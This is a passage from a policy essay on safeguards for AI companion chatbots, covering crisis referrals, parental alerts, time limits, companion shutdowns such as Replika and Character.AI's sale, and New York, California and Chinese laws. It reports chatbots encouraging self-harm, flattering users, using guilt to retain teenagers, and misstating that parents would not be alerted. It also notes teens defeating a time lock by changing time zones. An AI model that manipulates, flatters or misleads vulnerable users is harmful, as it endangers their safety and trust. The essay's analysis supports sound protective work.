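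In an essay for Undark (2025), Ranjit Singh and Livia Garofalo of the research institute Data & Society call for frequent reminders during emotionally sensitive conversations that the user is talking to an AI, because a single notice at the start is not enough. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo disagree. They argue that such reminders are unlikely to do much for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot, and could add to the distress of those who are already isolated (UW-Milwaukee, *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*). A, for example, already knows that the chatbot isn't a person, and a reminder late at night may mostly make A more aware of being alone.

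Their paper is an opinion piece, and Michigan State University (2026) says the two researchers want studies of how reminders affect dependence and which wording works best. Until those studies are done, reminders are easiest to justify when a user seems confused about what they are talking to. If users dismiss reminders within a second, or start apologising for talking to a machine, the reminders are failing.

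### Crisis lines

Referring someone to a crisis line also keeps the conversation private, and it can put them in touch with a trained person within minutes. But it is still hard to get them to make contact. Gemini's one-touch option is meant to make that easier, and Johannes Heidecke, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, told the newsletter Platformer that pressing a button might be easier than switching to the phone app.

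Chatbots also refer the wrong people to crisis resources. Psychiatrists advising Common Sense Media decided in advance that 201 of its mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource. ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its replies to these prompts before the teen launch and 23% afterwards. For suicide and self-harm, the figure fell from 88% to 77%, and for depression, from 63% to 3%. Yet ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which needed one. A teenager who gets a crisis referral for losing focus in maths may not read a later one when they need it.

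But scoring replies by whether they include a hotline number can make a sensible reply look like a failure. According to OpenAI's help pages, a crisis line may not be the right tool for someone who needs regular therapy or immediate medical attention, such as after an overdose. Over the same 201 prompts, the share of replies that encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%.

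Using two separate systems to detect trouble can catch cases that one would miss. Ash has a safety classifier as well as the model that talks to the user. The classifier missed 80 sessions that clinicians confirmed as involving suicidal thoughts or self-injury, but the model had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. The study doesn't show how many users then contacted anyone, which is the result that matters most.

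### Time limits

An operator can enforce a time limit without analysing any messages, which protects users' privacy. But the limit applies regardless of what a user needs at the time. A midnight lockout might help one 15-year-old get to sleep and leave another alone with a panic attack, so a locked app should still offer a way to reach help.

Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set Quiet Hours, which block access to ChatGPT for part of the day. Common Sense Media found that the lock worked until the teenager changed the device's time zone. That flaw is easy to fix, but teenagers can also switch to another chatbot, and ChatGPT's usage data will then show only that they stopped using ChatGPT. Common Sense Media tested only whether the lock worked, not whether anyone slept better or saw more of their friends.

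B wants to cut down, so a limit that B chooses is better justified than one imposed on every adult. If B keeps overriding that limit, this is more specific evidence of impaired control than three hours of use.

### Alerts to a parent or trusted contact

An alert can bring in somebody who knows the user and can check on them in person. The case for alerts is clearest when nobody else knows there is a problem. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her parents, therapist or best friend. She later died by suicide. An alert might have given one of them a chance to help, but she might not have confided in ChatGPT if she had known it could send one.

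Common Sense Media tested parental alerts on more than a dozen new teen accounts. Testers explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for between a few minutes and an hour, and no parent received an alert. OpenAI responded that alerts work only after the accounts have been linked for about three hours. Some of the test accounts had been linked for longer, so the delay explains only part of the failure.

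Older accounts did produce a few alerts. Before the teen launch, testers ran 990 prompts on one account over several weeks and received two alerts, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. Afterwards they ran 450 prompts on another account and again received two, both within the hour. A parent needs to hear about a crisis only once, so the count in the headline of Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) is less damning than it sounds. The lack of alerts on the new accounts is more worrying, because a teenager's first disclosure may be the only one. Common Sense Media says that some mental health apps for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes in similar tests.

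Alerts can also put a teenager in danger. One of the testers' invented characters, a 14-year-old with an abusive father, wrote that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. An alert system should let such a teenager name a different adult. Alerts also don't help families if parents never set them up, and Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* says that parents usually don't set up parental controls.

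OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for adults that avoids some of these problems. The user nominates one adult, who must accept the role. If automated systems detect a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then decide whether to send the contact a short message without a transcript. OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour and admits that an alert may not always reflect what the user is going through.

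The main weakness is that people have to find the feature first. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer opened a new account and saw no mention of it. When she asked, ChatGPT suggested that she was thinking of another app. The feature didn't work in voice mode. OpenAI reported "good adoption" without giving a number. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside said that focus group participants at her organisation who had lived with suicidal thoughts wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, doubted that a chatbot could persuade people to nominate anyone if they believe they are a burden.

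People need to know before they confide in a chatbot that it may alert someone else. In *Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists*, people with experience of eating disorders wanted the chatbot to explain at the start that it would alert other services if it identified a risk. But in one of Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT told the user of a linked teen account that it wouldn't contact their parents, although parental alerts were on. A teenager who confides because of that promise and is then reported may never again confide in a chatbot or their parents.

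### Human review

Human review can stop a bad alert before it goes out, but it also lets a stranger read some of a person's most private writing. Operators already use human review in several situations. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) lists human review of possible harm to others among OpenAI's safeguards, along with crisis referrals for self-harm.

The base rate determines how many alarms reviewers must read. At five minutes each, the 51,350 alarms from the first detector would take about 4,280 hours, a week's work for 107 people. The 99.9% detector would need five reviewers for each million users. A service with a billion weekly users would still need 5,000, so the "small team" that OpenAI describes can cope only if few users have nominated a contact or the automated filter passes on very few conversations. A strict filter protects privacy but also prevents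 reviewers from seeing many of the real cases. A growing backlog, or reviewers who approve nearly everything, would show that the system is failing.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that monitoring for safety can turn into surveillance, especially if an operator keeps the results as a profile or uses them to increase engagement. A record that B becomes distressed when the companion seems distant would help a reviewer, but also somebody trying to sell B a subscription. Reviewers should see only the part of the conversation they need, and the operator should delete the flag once it is no longer needed.

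### When conversations get long

All these responses depend on the chatbot still behaving well when trouble appears, which may be hours into a conversation. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could weaken as a conversation grew. ChatGPT might give a hotline number when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) likewise found that chatbots gave good, apparently scripted answers to single prompts but missed hints and got distracted in longer conversations.

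OpenAI said in October 2025 that its newest models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry warning signs from one chat to the next. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious risks. The company reports that its updates improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the signs were spread over several conversations. The notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes, and a mistaken note could make ChatGPT respond more cautiously for no reason the user can see.

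Evaluators need to test for this separately. *EMPATH* (2026) scores whether a chatbot notices a crisis, offers resources and keeps reassessing the risk, because it might succeed at the second message and lose track by the eighth. *TherapyProbe* (2026) uses another language model to play 12 kinds of user, and looks for problems such as sympathetic replies becoming mechanical. Simulated users avoid exposing real people to a dangerous chatbot, and they help make up for the shortage of real transcripts. Lindahl reports that the same shortage has led Carnegie Mellon researchers to use court documents. But simulated users may never go quiet, change the subject or pretend to be fine, as real users might.

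### Testing a friend that is also a therapist

At a Data & Society panel in February 2026, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology asked where the line falls between acting like someone's friend and giving therapeutic support. She said this makes general-purpose chatbots hard to build, test for safety and regulate. If B writes "I can't face work tomorrow", a friend might agree that the job sounds awful and suggest a film. A therapist might ask whether staying at home last week made it harder to go back. An evaluator who expects one of these replies will mark down the other. That may be one reason the three AI judges in *aipsy-judge* agreed more about whether there was a crisis than about how well the chatbot handled it.

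Singh and Garofalo argue that a chatbot's obligations should depend on what it is doing in the conversation, whatever its label. An evaluator could apply this by first requiring every chatbot, at a minimum, to detect signs of danger, avoid reinforcing delusions and help the user reach a person. The evaluator could then judge the rest of the conversation by what the user was asking for at each point, since B may want a friend at nine o'clock and something closer to a therapist by ten. A company that claims its product treats depression should also have to show in a trial that it does. Luca Belli, the AI safety lead at the mental health company Spring Health, told the panel that evaluation has to keep evolving because the way people use chatbots is changing so fast.

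### What to measure after launch

Companies already count sessions and returning users, but they can learn little from these figures about whether people are well. When Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users a second time, 108 of those who answered had stopped using it. The company can't tell from its logs whether those people had made friends or become too depressed to open the app. To find out, it would have to ask them. It would also have to ask a random sample of current users how often they see other people, how they are sleeping and whether they have tried to cut down.

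To find the cases its detector misses, a company has to check conversations that the detector did not flag. In the random sample of 600 Ash sessions, the model had offered crisis resources in all six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury. That is reassuring, but even with no failures in 600 sessions, the true failure rate could still be about one in 200. The company should also record how many alerts were right, how long each took, and how many people used the crisis button. Nguyen and colleagues advise against combining different kinds of reliance into one score, because a fall in flattery-seeking could hide a rise in people giving up their friends.

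A company that introduces alerts needs a separate measure of how candid its users are. If mentions of suicide fall by half in the following month, users may be safer, or they may have stopped disclosing suicidal thoughts. Anonymous surveys could help distinguish between these explanations, as could introducing alerts in some regions before others.

The company also has to choose when to ask users for feedback. Late in a test conversation about going four days without sleep and hearing voices, ChatGPT asked Common Sense Media's tester which of two responses they preferred. An hour into another test conversation, about disordered eating, it asked for an App Store rating.

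## Changing or ending a companion without causing harm

If an operator's checks show that its companion is harming people, changing it or switching it off can hurt people too, because some of them will lose their main source of comfort overnight. Knox and colleagues list vulnerability to a product's closure among the harmful traits of AI companions.

Whoever orders a change to a companion should weigh users' grief against the harm the change prevents. Grief alone doesn't show that the operator was wrong to act, because someone may miss a companion that was making them ill, much as a smoker misses cigarettes. Suppose a companion with a million users encourages 100 of them to hurt themselves. Removing its romantic mode would protect all 100 but make 50,000 people miserable for two weeks. Most of us would accept that. But if blocking replies that encourage self-harm would protect the same 100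 people, also removing the romantic mode would make the 50,000 miserable without protecting anyone else.

### Replika's update in 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika tightened its age checks and, without warning, removed erotic role-play for users worldwide. Companions that had flirted the day before now replied "let's change the subject". Roughly half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion, and some took the refusals as rejection. Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before February restore the old version.

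*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,072 Reddit posts from the month before the update with 9,721 from the rest of February. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%), and those mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. The researchers also read 100 posts related to serious mental health effects. Of these, 34 explicitly described mental health struggles, and 32 blamed them on changes in Replika. These figures can't show what share of users suffered, because upset people had more reason to post.

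The researchers then asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine an update. Those who imagined their companion turning cold rated their mourning at 51 out of 100 on average. Letting them go back to the old version lowered the average, but only to 39. The same option may also unsettle people who have lost nothing, since it raised mourning from 8 to 16 among participants whose imagined companion hadn't changed.

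Users can feel a sense of loss even when a change improves their companion. In another experiment, with 302 users, mourning averaged 14 when nothing changed, 21 when the companion got better at understanding language, and 40 when it became able to talk to thousands more users and be in love with hundreds of them at once. An engineer might call both changes upgrades, so operators need to ask users what a change would mean to them before releasing it.

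### GPT-4o and the Harvard comparison

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan et al., 2026) describes a wave of protest from users who considered GPT-4o a friend or companion. It cites an analysis of their #Keep4o campaign, which found that people objected partly because they relied on the model to get things done, partly because they saw it as irreplaceable, and partly because they wanted to choose which model they used. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, but withdrew it again in February 2026.

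*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a Harvard study that compared this update with Replika's. De Freitas and his team classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika communities and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT communities. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% of the Replika posts and 15% of the ChatGPT posts also mentioned mental health, using terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". De Freitas notes that in both groups, people who wrote about the chatbot as a partner they were attached to more often showed signs of poor mental health.

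We can't conclude that advance notice explains the milder reaction to GPT-5. OpenAI had publicised the model beforehand, while Replika gave no warning of its change, but most people don't use ChatGPT as a companion, and the two companies changed different things. De Freitas also expects people who post on Reddit to react more strongly than the average user.

GPT-5 was reportedly colder and less sycophantic than its predecessor. Some of what users missed was therefore sycophancy, which could reinforce a delusion or a bad decision. OpenAI could have made the change more gently, but it could not have removed the risk while keeping all of the old model's agreeableness.

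### What makes a disruption worse

Do and colleagues found 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a platform changed or ended its users' companions. They analysed 19 of these using 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments. For each case, they used posts from the previous 90 days and from communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to estimate what people would have written over the next two weeks if the platform had changed nothing.

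When a disruption began, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%. The odds of suicidal expression rose by about 11.5%, though the plausible range included no change. If 10 in every 1,000 posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 11 would have done so afterwards. The software classified posts by short runs of words, so it may have misclassified some that said an update had "killed" a companion.

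The rise in the odds of suicidal expression was 46% larger when the platform took away something the relationship depended on, such as a particular model or romantic conversation. When the platform offered no practical help, such as chat export, a refund or temporary access to the old version, the rise in the odds of loneliness was 49% larger. Platforms offered such help in only 8 of the 30 disruptions.

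The extra loneliness faded at a rate that would eliminate it in about ten days. People may have recovered, or the most upset may have stopped posting. The study also can't prove that practical help reduces distress, since companies that offer it may handle the whole change better. And it probably overrepresents changes that users hated, because it usually included a change only if there was a documented complaint about it.

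### Character.AI's ban, bankruptcy and sale

In October 2025, under legal and regulatory pressure after a 14-year-old's suicide, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by late November. It first limited these users to two hours of chat a day, then removed their access. According to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, the company called these steps "extraordinary" and in many respects more conservative than those of its peers.

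In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied Reddit posts about losing an AI companion. They consider the ban a much-needed intervention, but report that several users experienced it as "absolute hell". Neither they nor Do and colleagues measured whether the ban made teenagers safer. C, the invented 15-year-old in a romance with a persona, would have lost access to it about a month after the announcement. The two-hour limit might have helped C get used to the loss, or made C think about the persona all day.

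A year later, adults' companions were at risk too. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and set out to sell nearly everything it owned. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the sale included private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. It also included the risk scores the company had given to flagged users, which were created to protect people such as suicidal teenagers.

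Many users had reason to expect privacy. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a therapist persona that told testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that two days after the bankruptcy filing, a coalition of states told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy. The coalition, made up of 39 states and the District of Columbia, set nine conditions for anyone acquiring the platform and its users' data. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company filed a 48-page model contract for buyers in November that included none of the nine conditions.

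Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed the day before Character.AI selected it, made the opening bid of $10 million for the app. The deal required a court order allowing the chats to move without further consent from users, according to the headline of Rijo (2026), *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The judge accepted the opening bid on condition that Character.AI name the bidder's backer, which was the investment firm Octave Advisors, according to Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. By then, 41 states and the District of Columbia were objecting to the sale and asking the court to exclude at least children's conversations and other sensitive information. The court also ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale*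 (2026).

Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property for $20 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the Character.AI team wrote that adults' information would move with the platform so they could keep their characters and chats. The buyer would not receive the accounts or associated data of users under 18.

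The court had not approved either sale as of 5 December 2026. It has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete both sales around the end of the month.

Excluding minors' accounts would meet one of the states' main demands, but it may leave gaps. A 19-year-old's account may contain chats from when she was 16, and a child who gave a false date of birth may count as an adult. The states' objection covers chats that users created as minors, so it would include the 19-year-old's earlier ones. The company also didn't say in its announcement what would happen to the data it held back. Jones adds that the company may have built its models from data it had no right to collect. Leaving an account out of the sale wouldn't remove what a model had already learned from it.

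### How to withdraw a companion

An operator should stop a companion's dangerous behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm, immediately and without advance notice. The operator can usually make the rest of the change more slowly.

| Step | Evidence that it reduces distress |
|---|---|
| Change only what causes the harm | Observational |
| Give notice | One experiment; mixed observational results |
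| Offer the old version for a while, if it is safe | An experiment with imagined updates |
| Let users export their chats | Observational, and only in combination with other practical help |
| Reduce use gradually | None, but reasonable |
| Make the ending clear and let users choose their last day | Reddit posts, which can't separate cause from effect |
| Support users in distress | Little on its own, but reasonable |
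| Protect or delete intimate data | None needed, because the reason is privacy |

In the experiment on notice that Do and colleagues cite, people felt less loss when they were warned before an immersive AI conversation ended, and the most attached people benefited most. In Do and colleagues' own data, poor communication made no clear difference at first, but it was followed by a larger increase in expressions of depression over the following days. Nobody has established how much notice is enough. The companion app Soulmate gave its users about a week, which is very little time to replace someone you talk to every night. This is a judgement, but a month seems a sensible minimum for a planned closure.

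The notice should make clear whether the change is permanent. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who thought they could get their companion back often kept trying to repair it. One user repeatedly loaded old conversations into new systems, only for the companion to "glitch, and die again". Exported chats can therefore prolong grief as well as ease it. Research cited in *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) also found that people who moved companions to other platforms doubted whether the companions were still the same. Operators should still offer export, because many people will want the chats as keepsakes, but they shouldn't promise that a file can bring the companion back.

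The company should deliver this news itself. Having the companion announce that it has decided to leave would be a lie, and the user might experience it as a rejection. A company might be tempted to do this because users who believed that the companion had changed of its own accord were less likely to attempt a rescue than those who blamed the platform.

People who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find more closure, though they may have been readier to leave. Operators can at least let users choose their last day within the notice period. Poonsiriwong and colleagues sketch, but haven't tested, a companion that suggests parting once the user has made progress with other people. This might suit someone practising conversation, but A, the invented 61-year-old who lives alone, might feel dismissed.

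A gradual withdrawal should reduce the hours of use without changing the companion's personality, since a companion that slowly becomes cold gives users no clear ending. B, who wants to cut down from three hours a day, could agree to a daily limit that falls each week. During the withdrawal, the operator should keep a crisis line visible and have trained staff available.

These preparations cost money, which a failing company may not have. Embodied, which made the Moxie robot for children aged five to ten, shut down after a funding round collapsed. It introduced OpenMoxie so the community could keep the robot's basic functions working, but the closure was still very hard on families, both emotionally and technically. Operators should build export tools and set aside money for a closure while they are still solvent.

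Deleting every chat before a companion app is sold would keep users' secrets from the buyer, but it would also destroy companions that people want to keep. The fairest solution is to ask each adult whether to transfer, download or delete their chats. If someone doesn't answer, the operator could hold the chats securely for a fixed period and then delete them. Risk scores should go to the buyer only if the user agrees. Teenagers should receive their own downloads, because a parent who opens the file might learn that their child is gay or has described abuse at home. If some chats may be evidence in a lawsuit, the operator can preserve them under the court's supervision and leave them out of the sale.

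## How laws define the line

In July 2026, the two largest AI apps in China, Doubao and Qwen, gave users about ten days' notice that they would shut down the custom personas that millions of people had been talking to. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and* (2026) links the closures to a national regulation that took effect on 15 July. New York and California also passed laws on AI companionship in 2026, but the three governments draw the line in different places. New York lists things a chatbot may not do with a minor, California requires operators to find and reduce risks to children, and China forbids companies from inducing emotional dependence in users of any age.

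### The first laws: disclosure and crisis referral

The earliest laws required little more than telling users they were talking to a chatbot and responding to talk of suicide. Pluribus News' *N.Y. enacts companion chatbot guardrails* reports that New York became the first US state to regulate companion chatbots when Governor Kathy Hochul signed rules for them as part of the state budget. The rules require operators to keep reminding users that they aren't talking to a human and to refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

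California followed in 2025 with SB 243. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the law requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would think it was human, and to publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images.

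These rules are easy to check, but they do little about overreliance, because attached users usually know that they are talking to software. C, the hypothetical 15-year-old in a romance with a persona, would have received a reminder every three hours but could have continued it.

### New York's twelve barred features

New York's newer law, S9051, goes much further. Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. As passed, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that operators may not provide to anyone under 18.

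| Clause | What the chatbot may not do with a minor |
|---|---|
| (a) | Suggest that it is human or alive, or has human emotions, even as a fictional character |
| (b) | State or imply a personal or professional relationship, or a role as an authority figure |
| (c) | Present output as its own opinion or as an emotional appeal |
| (d) | Flatter the user or be sycophantic |
| (e) | Ask about or discuss the user's emotions beyond directly answering a prompt |
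| (f) | Use health, well-being or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago |
| (g) | Deceive minors about being mechanical and non-sentient |
| (h) | Simulate companionship in other ways that the attorney general specifies |
| (i) | Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse |
| (j) | Encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help |
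| (k) | Put engagement ahead of its safety guardrails |
| (l) | Produce or facilitate sexually explicit material |

Few people would defend a chatbot that breaks clause (i), (j) or (l). The first few clauses are more ambitious because they target the user's bond with the chatbot. Hochul said that no company should be peddling to children chatbots that encourage self-harm or pretend "to be their friend or more" (quoted in Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). When C's persona says it will be miserable alone, it breaks at least two clauses by claiming an emotion and making an emotional appeal.

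The same clauses also cover far more innocent behaviour. A student who asks a chatbot to play Julius Caesar for a history project wants a fictional human character, which clause (a) appears to forbid. A chatbot that calls itself her maths tutor may imply a professional relationship. If she shows it a poem and it calls the last line lovely, that might be an honest assessment, an opinion of its own or flattery, and the act defines none of these. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection, told the Associated Press that the wording raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". ABC News published the interview in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

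The attorney general can answer some of these questions by issuing regulations. According to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*, the attorney general's office also helped develop the bill, so the people who will enforce it know what worried its sponsors. They may well ignore the compliment about the poem, but an operator can't be sure of that, and each violation could cost it up to $25,000. The act doesn't define what counts as one violation, so if a court counted every message separately, 40 compliments could cost up to $1 million. A cautious operator might make its chatbot cold to every child, including those in distress.

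#### Why the act covers ChatGPT

The act applies to any generative AI system that people can talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". That describes ChatGPT as well as Replika. The act exempts customer service bots and tools for research, efficiency or technical help, but only if they can't respond on other topics. A general-purpose assistant will talk about almost anything, so it isn't exempt.

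Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reports that the Business Council of New York State objected to an earlier draft of the New York bill, saying it was so broad that it "would effectively ban minors" from using increasingly essential tools. Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, replied that lawmakers could no longer tell parents that the lawmakers weren't taking children's safety seriously. He cited Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family blames ChatGPT for his suicide.

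In his reply, Bores explains why he wanted a law, but doesn't show that the definition has to be so wide. A better defence is that children mostly use general-purpose assistants, so a law limited to products sold as companions wouldn't have covered the chatbot he was talking about. The act also lets operators keep serving minors if they switch off the listed features for them. But an assistant can't easily help with an essay when opinions or encouragement are switched off.

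### Two kind messages in New York

Suppose C's operator has removed the romance, and C, in New York, now talks to an ordinary, friendly chatbot. One afternoon in January 2027, the chatbot sends C an unprompted message: "How are you feeling today?"

The message meets clause (e) because it is a question about C's emotions and C had written nothing to prompt it. The clause applies whether or not the question was kind or C was glad to get it. If C had first written "I've had a horrible day", the same question would probably count as a direct response, but "Can you check my essay?" would not invite it in the same way. Someone could also argue that the question implies a personal relationship under clause (b), but that argument is weaker, since a school nurse might ask the same thing of a child she had never met.

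The chatbot's second message is "You told me last week you were struggling." This meets clause (f) because it uses information about C's well-being from an earlier session. It also meets clause (e) if C hasn't raised the subject. If C asks, "Do you remember what I told you last week?", clause (e) no longer applies, but clause (f) still does because it has no exception for users who want to be remembered. It's unclear whether the chatbot could even remind C about struggling with fractions, since clause (f) also covers "matters personal to the user".

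More seriously, clause (f) has no exception for safety. Suppose C says on Thursday that life isn't worth living, and the chatbot refers C to a crisis line. The next Tuesday, while doing chemistry homework, C writes, "I can't do this any more." A friend who remembered Thursday would ask what C meant, but a chatbot that did so would be using information about C's mental health from an earlier session. The same clause appears to cover OpenAI's notes that carry warning signs from one chat to the next when the user is a minor. An operator could argue that the legislature can't have intended this, because New York's earlier law requires operators to detect suicidal thoughts. That argument might succeed, but an exception in the text would be safer.

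The bill's sponsors wanted to restrict kind messages as well as cruel ones because kind messages can create the attachment that makes users vulnerable to guilt. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises the sponsor's memo, which describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users cast them aside, using guilt to keep them talking. Chatbots build attachment partly by asking how someone feels and remembering the answer. A helpful check-in and a manipulative one can use identical words, so a rule that allowed only the helpful kind would require a regulator to know why the chatbot had sent the message. On this view, a parent or a friend should ask how a young person feels, rather than a chatbot. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for the bill, says more than 300 New York mental health practitioners endorsed it.

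This is a reasonable argument for clause (e), at least when the question arrives as a notification designed to bring a child back to the app, but a poor reason to make a chatbot disregard last week's suicidal thoughts. The legislature could fix that with one sentence. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) explains that New York's governor can agree to sign a bill in exchange for revisions, called chapter amendments, so operators should check for changes to the October text.

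### California's duty to reduce risk

In 2025 California's legislature first passed a bill closer to a ban, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm. Almost any language model can do that if a user pushes hard enough. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill but promised to work on another.

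The result was SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), from 1 July 2027 an operator must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it finds. The law doesn't require the chatbot to be incapable of harm. Independent auditors must check the operator's compliance by 2029 and every two years after that.

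Psychological harm counts only if it is severe and an operator could reasonably foresee it happening to "a reasonable child". But severe harm from chatbots may fall mainly on a few unusually vulnerable children, such as one who is becoming manic, and an operator could argue that a reasonable child would not have been severely harmed. New York's rule on deception protects such children better because it explicitly covers "credulous and unthinking minors".

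SB 1119 also requires operators that admit children to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from doing any of 14 things, including expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be capable of emotion, discouraging breaks and encouraging reliance on it for emotional support. One item covers praise or flattery that is "disproportionate to the context", which is still vague but leaves room to tell a child that her poem is good. Because operators only have to take reasonable measures, one overly flattering reply doesn't necessarily break the law.

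Some protections are default settings that only a parent can change:

- The chatbot doesn't carry earlier conversations into new ones, with looser rules for those aged 16 and 17.
- Push notifications are off.
- A single session lasts at most one hour.
- Total use across the operator's companion chatbots is at most two hours a day.

If no parent has linked an account, the settings stay as they are. These numbers are precautions, because no trial has identified a safe amount of use.

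The law is more cautious about telling parents about a crisis. When an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either alert a linked parent or give the child a quick way to reach a crisis line. It may not alert the parent if doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm, and it must tell the child when it is alerting the parent. These limits would help the teenager whose father might hurt her. However, a separate rule requires the operator to notify a parent, if practicable, once it knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. That rule doesn't repeat the exception for dangerous parents.

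Business groups thought an earlier draft too prescriptive, and the American Innovators Network said it would impose disproportionate costs on startups. Legislators partly accepted this. They required audits every two years instead of every year, and exempted operators with annual revenue below $500 million from audits until 2032. The exemption helps small companies, but it may also cover several companion apps. In the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, Buffy Wicks, one of the bill's three authors, said that they had "negotiated for months with stakeholders" and kept the essential safeguards.

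The new law may also leave a six-month gap in protections for minors. It deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the reminder every three hours. Most California laws take effect on 1 January, and the law sets no later date for the deletion, but the new rules for children's chats don't start until 1 July. Until then, the only protections for minors in California's companion law would apparently be its general disclosure and crisis rules. Operators can and should keep the reminders on during that time.

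#### The same two messages in California

After July 2027, C's chatbot couldn't send "How are you feeling today?" as a push notification unless a parent had turned notifications on. The chatbot could probably ask the same question lawfully when C opened the app, because asking once about C's feelings doesn't involve claiming to have emotions or encouraging C to rely on the chatbot. Adding "You can always come to me first" would increase the operator's legal risk, because it could encourage that reliance.

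A chatbot needs memory to say "You told me last week you were struggling," and California's law keeps memory off for a 15-year-old unless a parent turns it on. But the law's definition of memory excludes information needed to keep a child safe, an exception that New York's clause (f) lacks. Without a parent's permission, the chatbot could therefore ask about suicidal thoughts the child mentioned last Thursday, but not about a quarrel with a friend.

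### China's ban on inducing dependence

China's Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies issued their measures on 10 April 2026. The measures cover services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating in order to provide continuing emotional interaction. A complete Japanese translation by a law firm, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), shows how far they go beyond the American laws. Several of the main rules apply to adults:

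- Article 8 forbids pandering to users excessively in ways that induce dependence or addiction and damage their real relationships.
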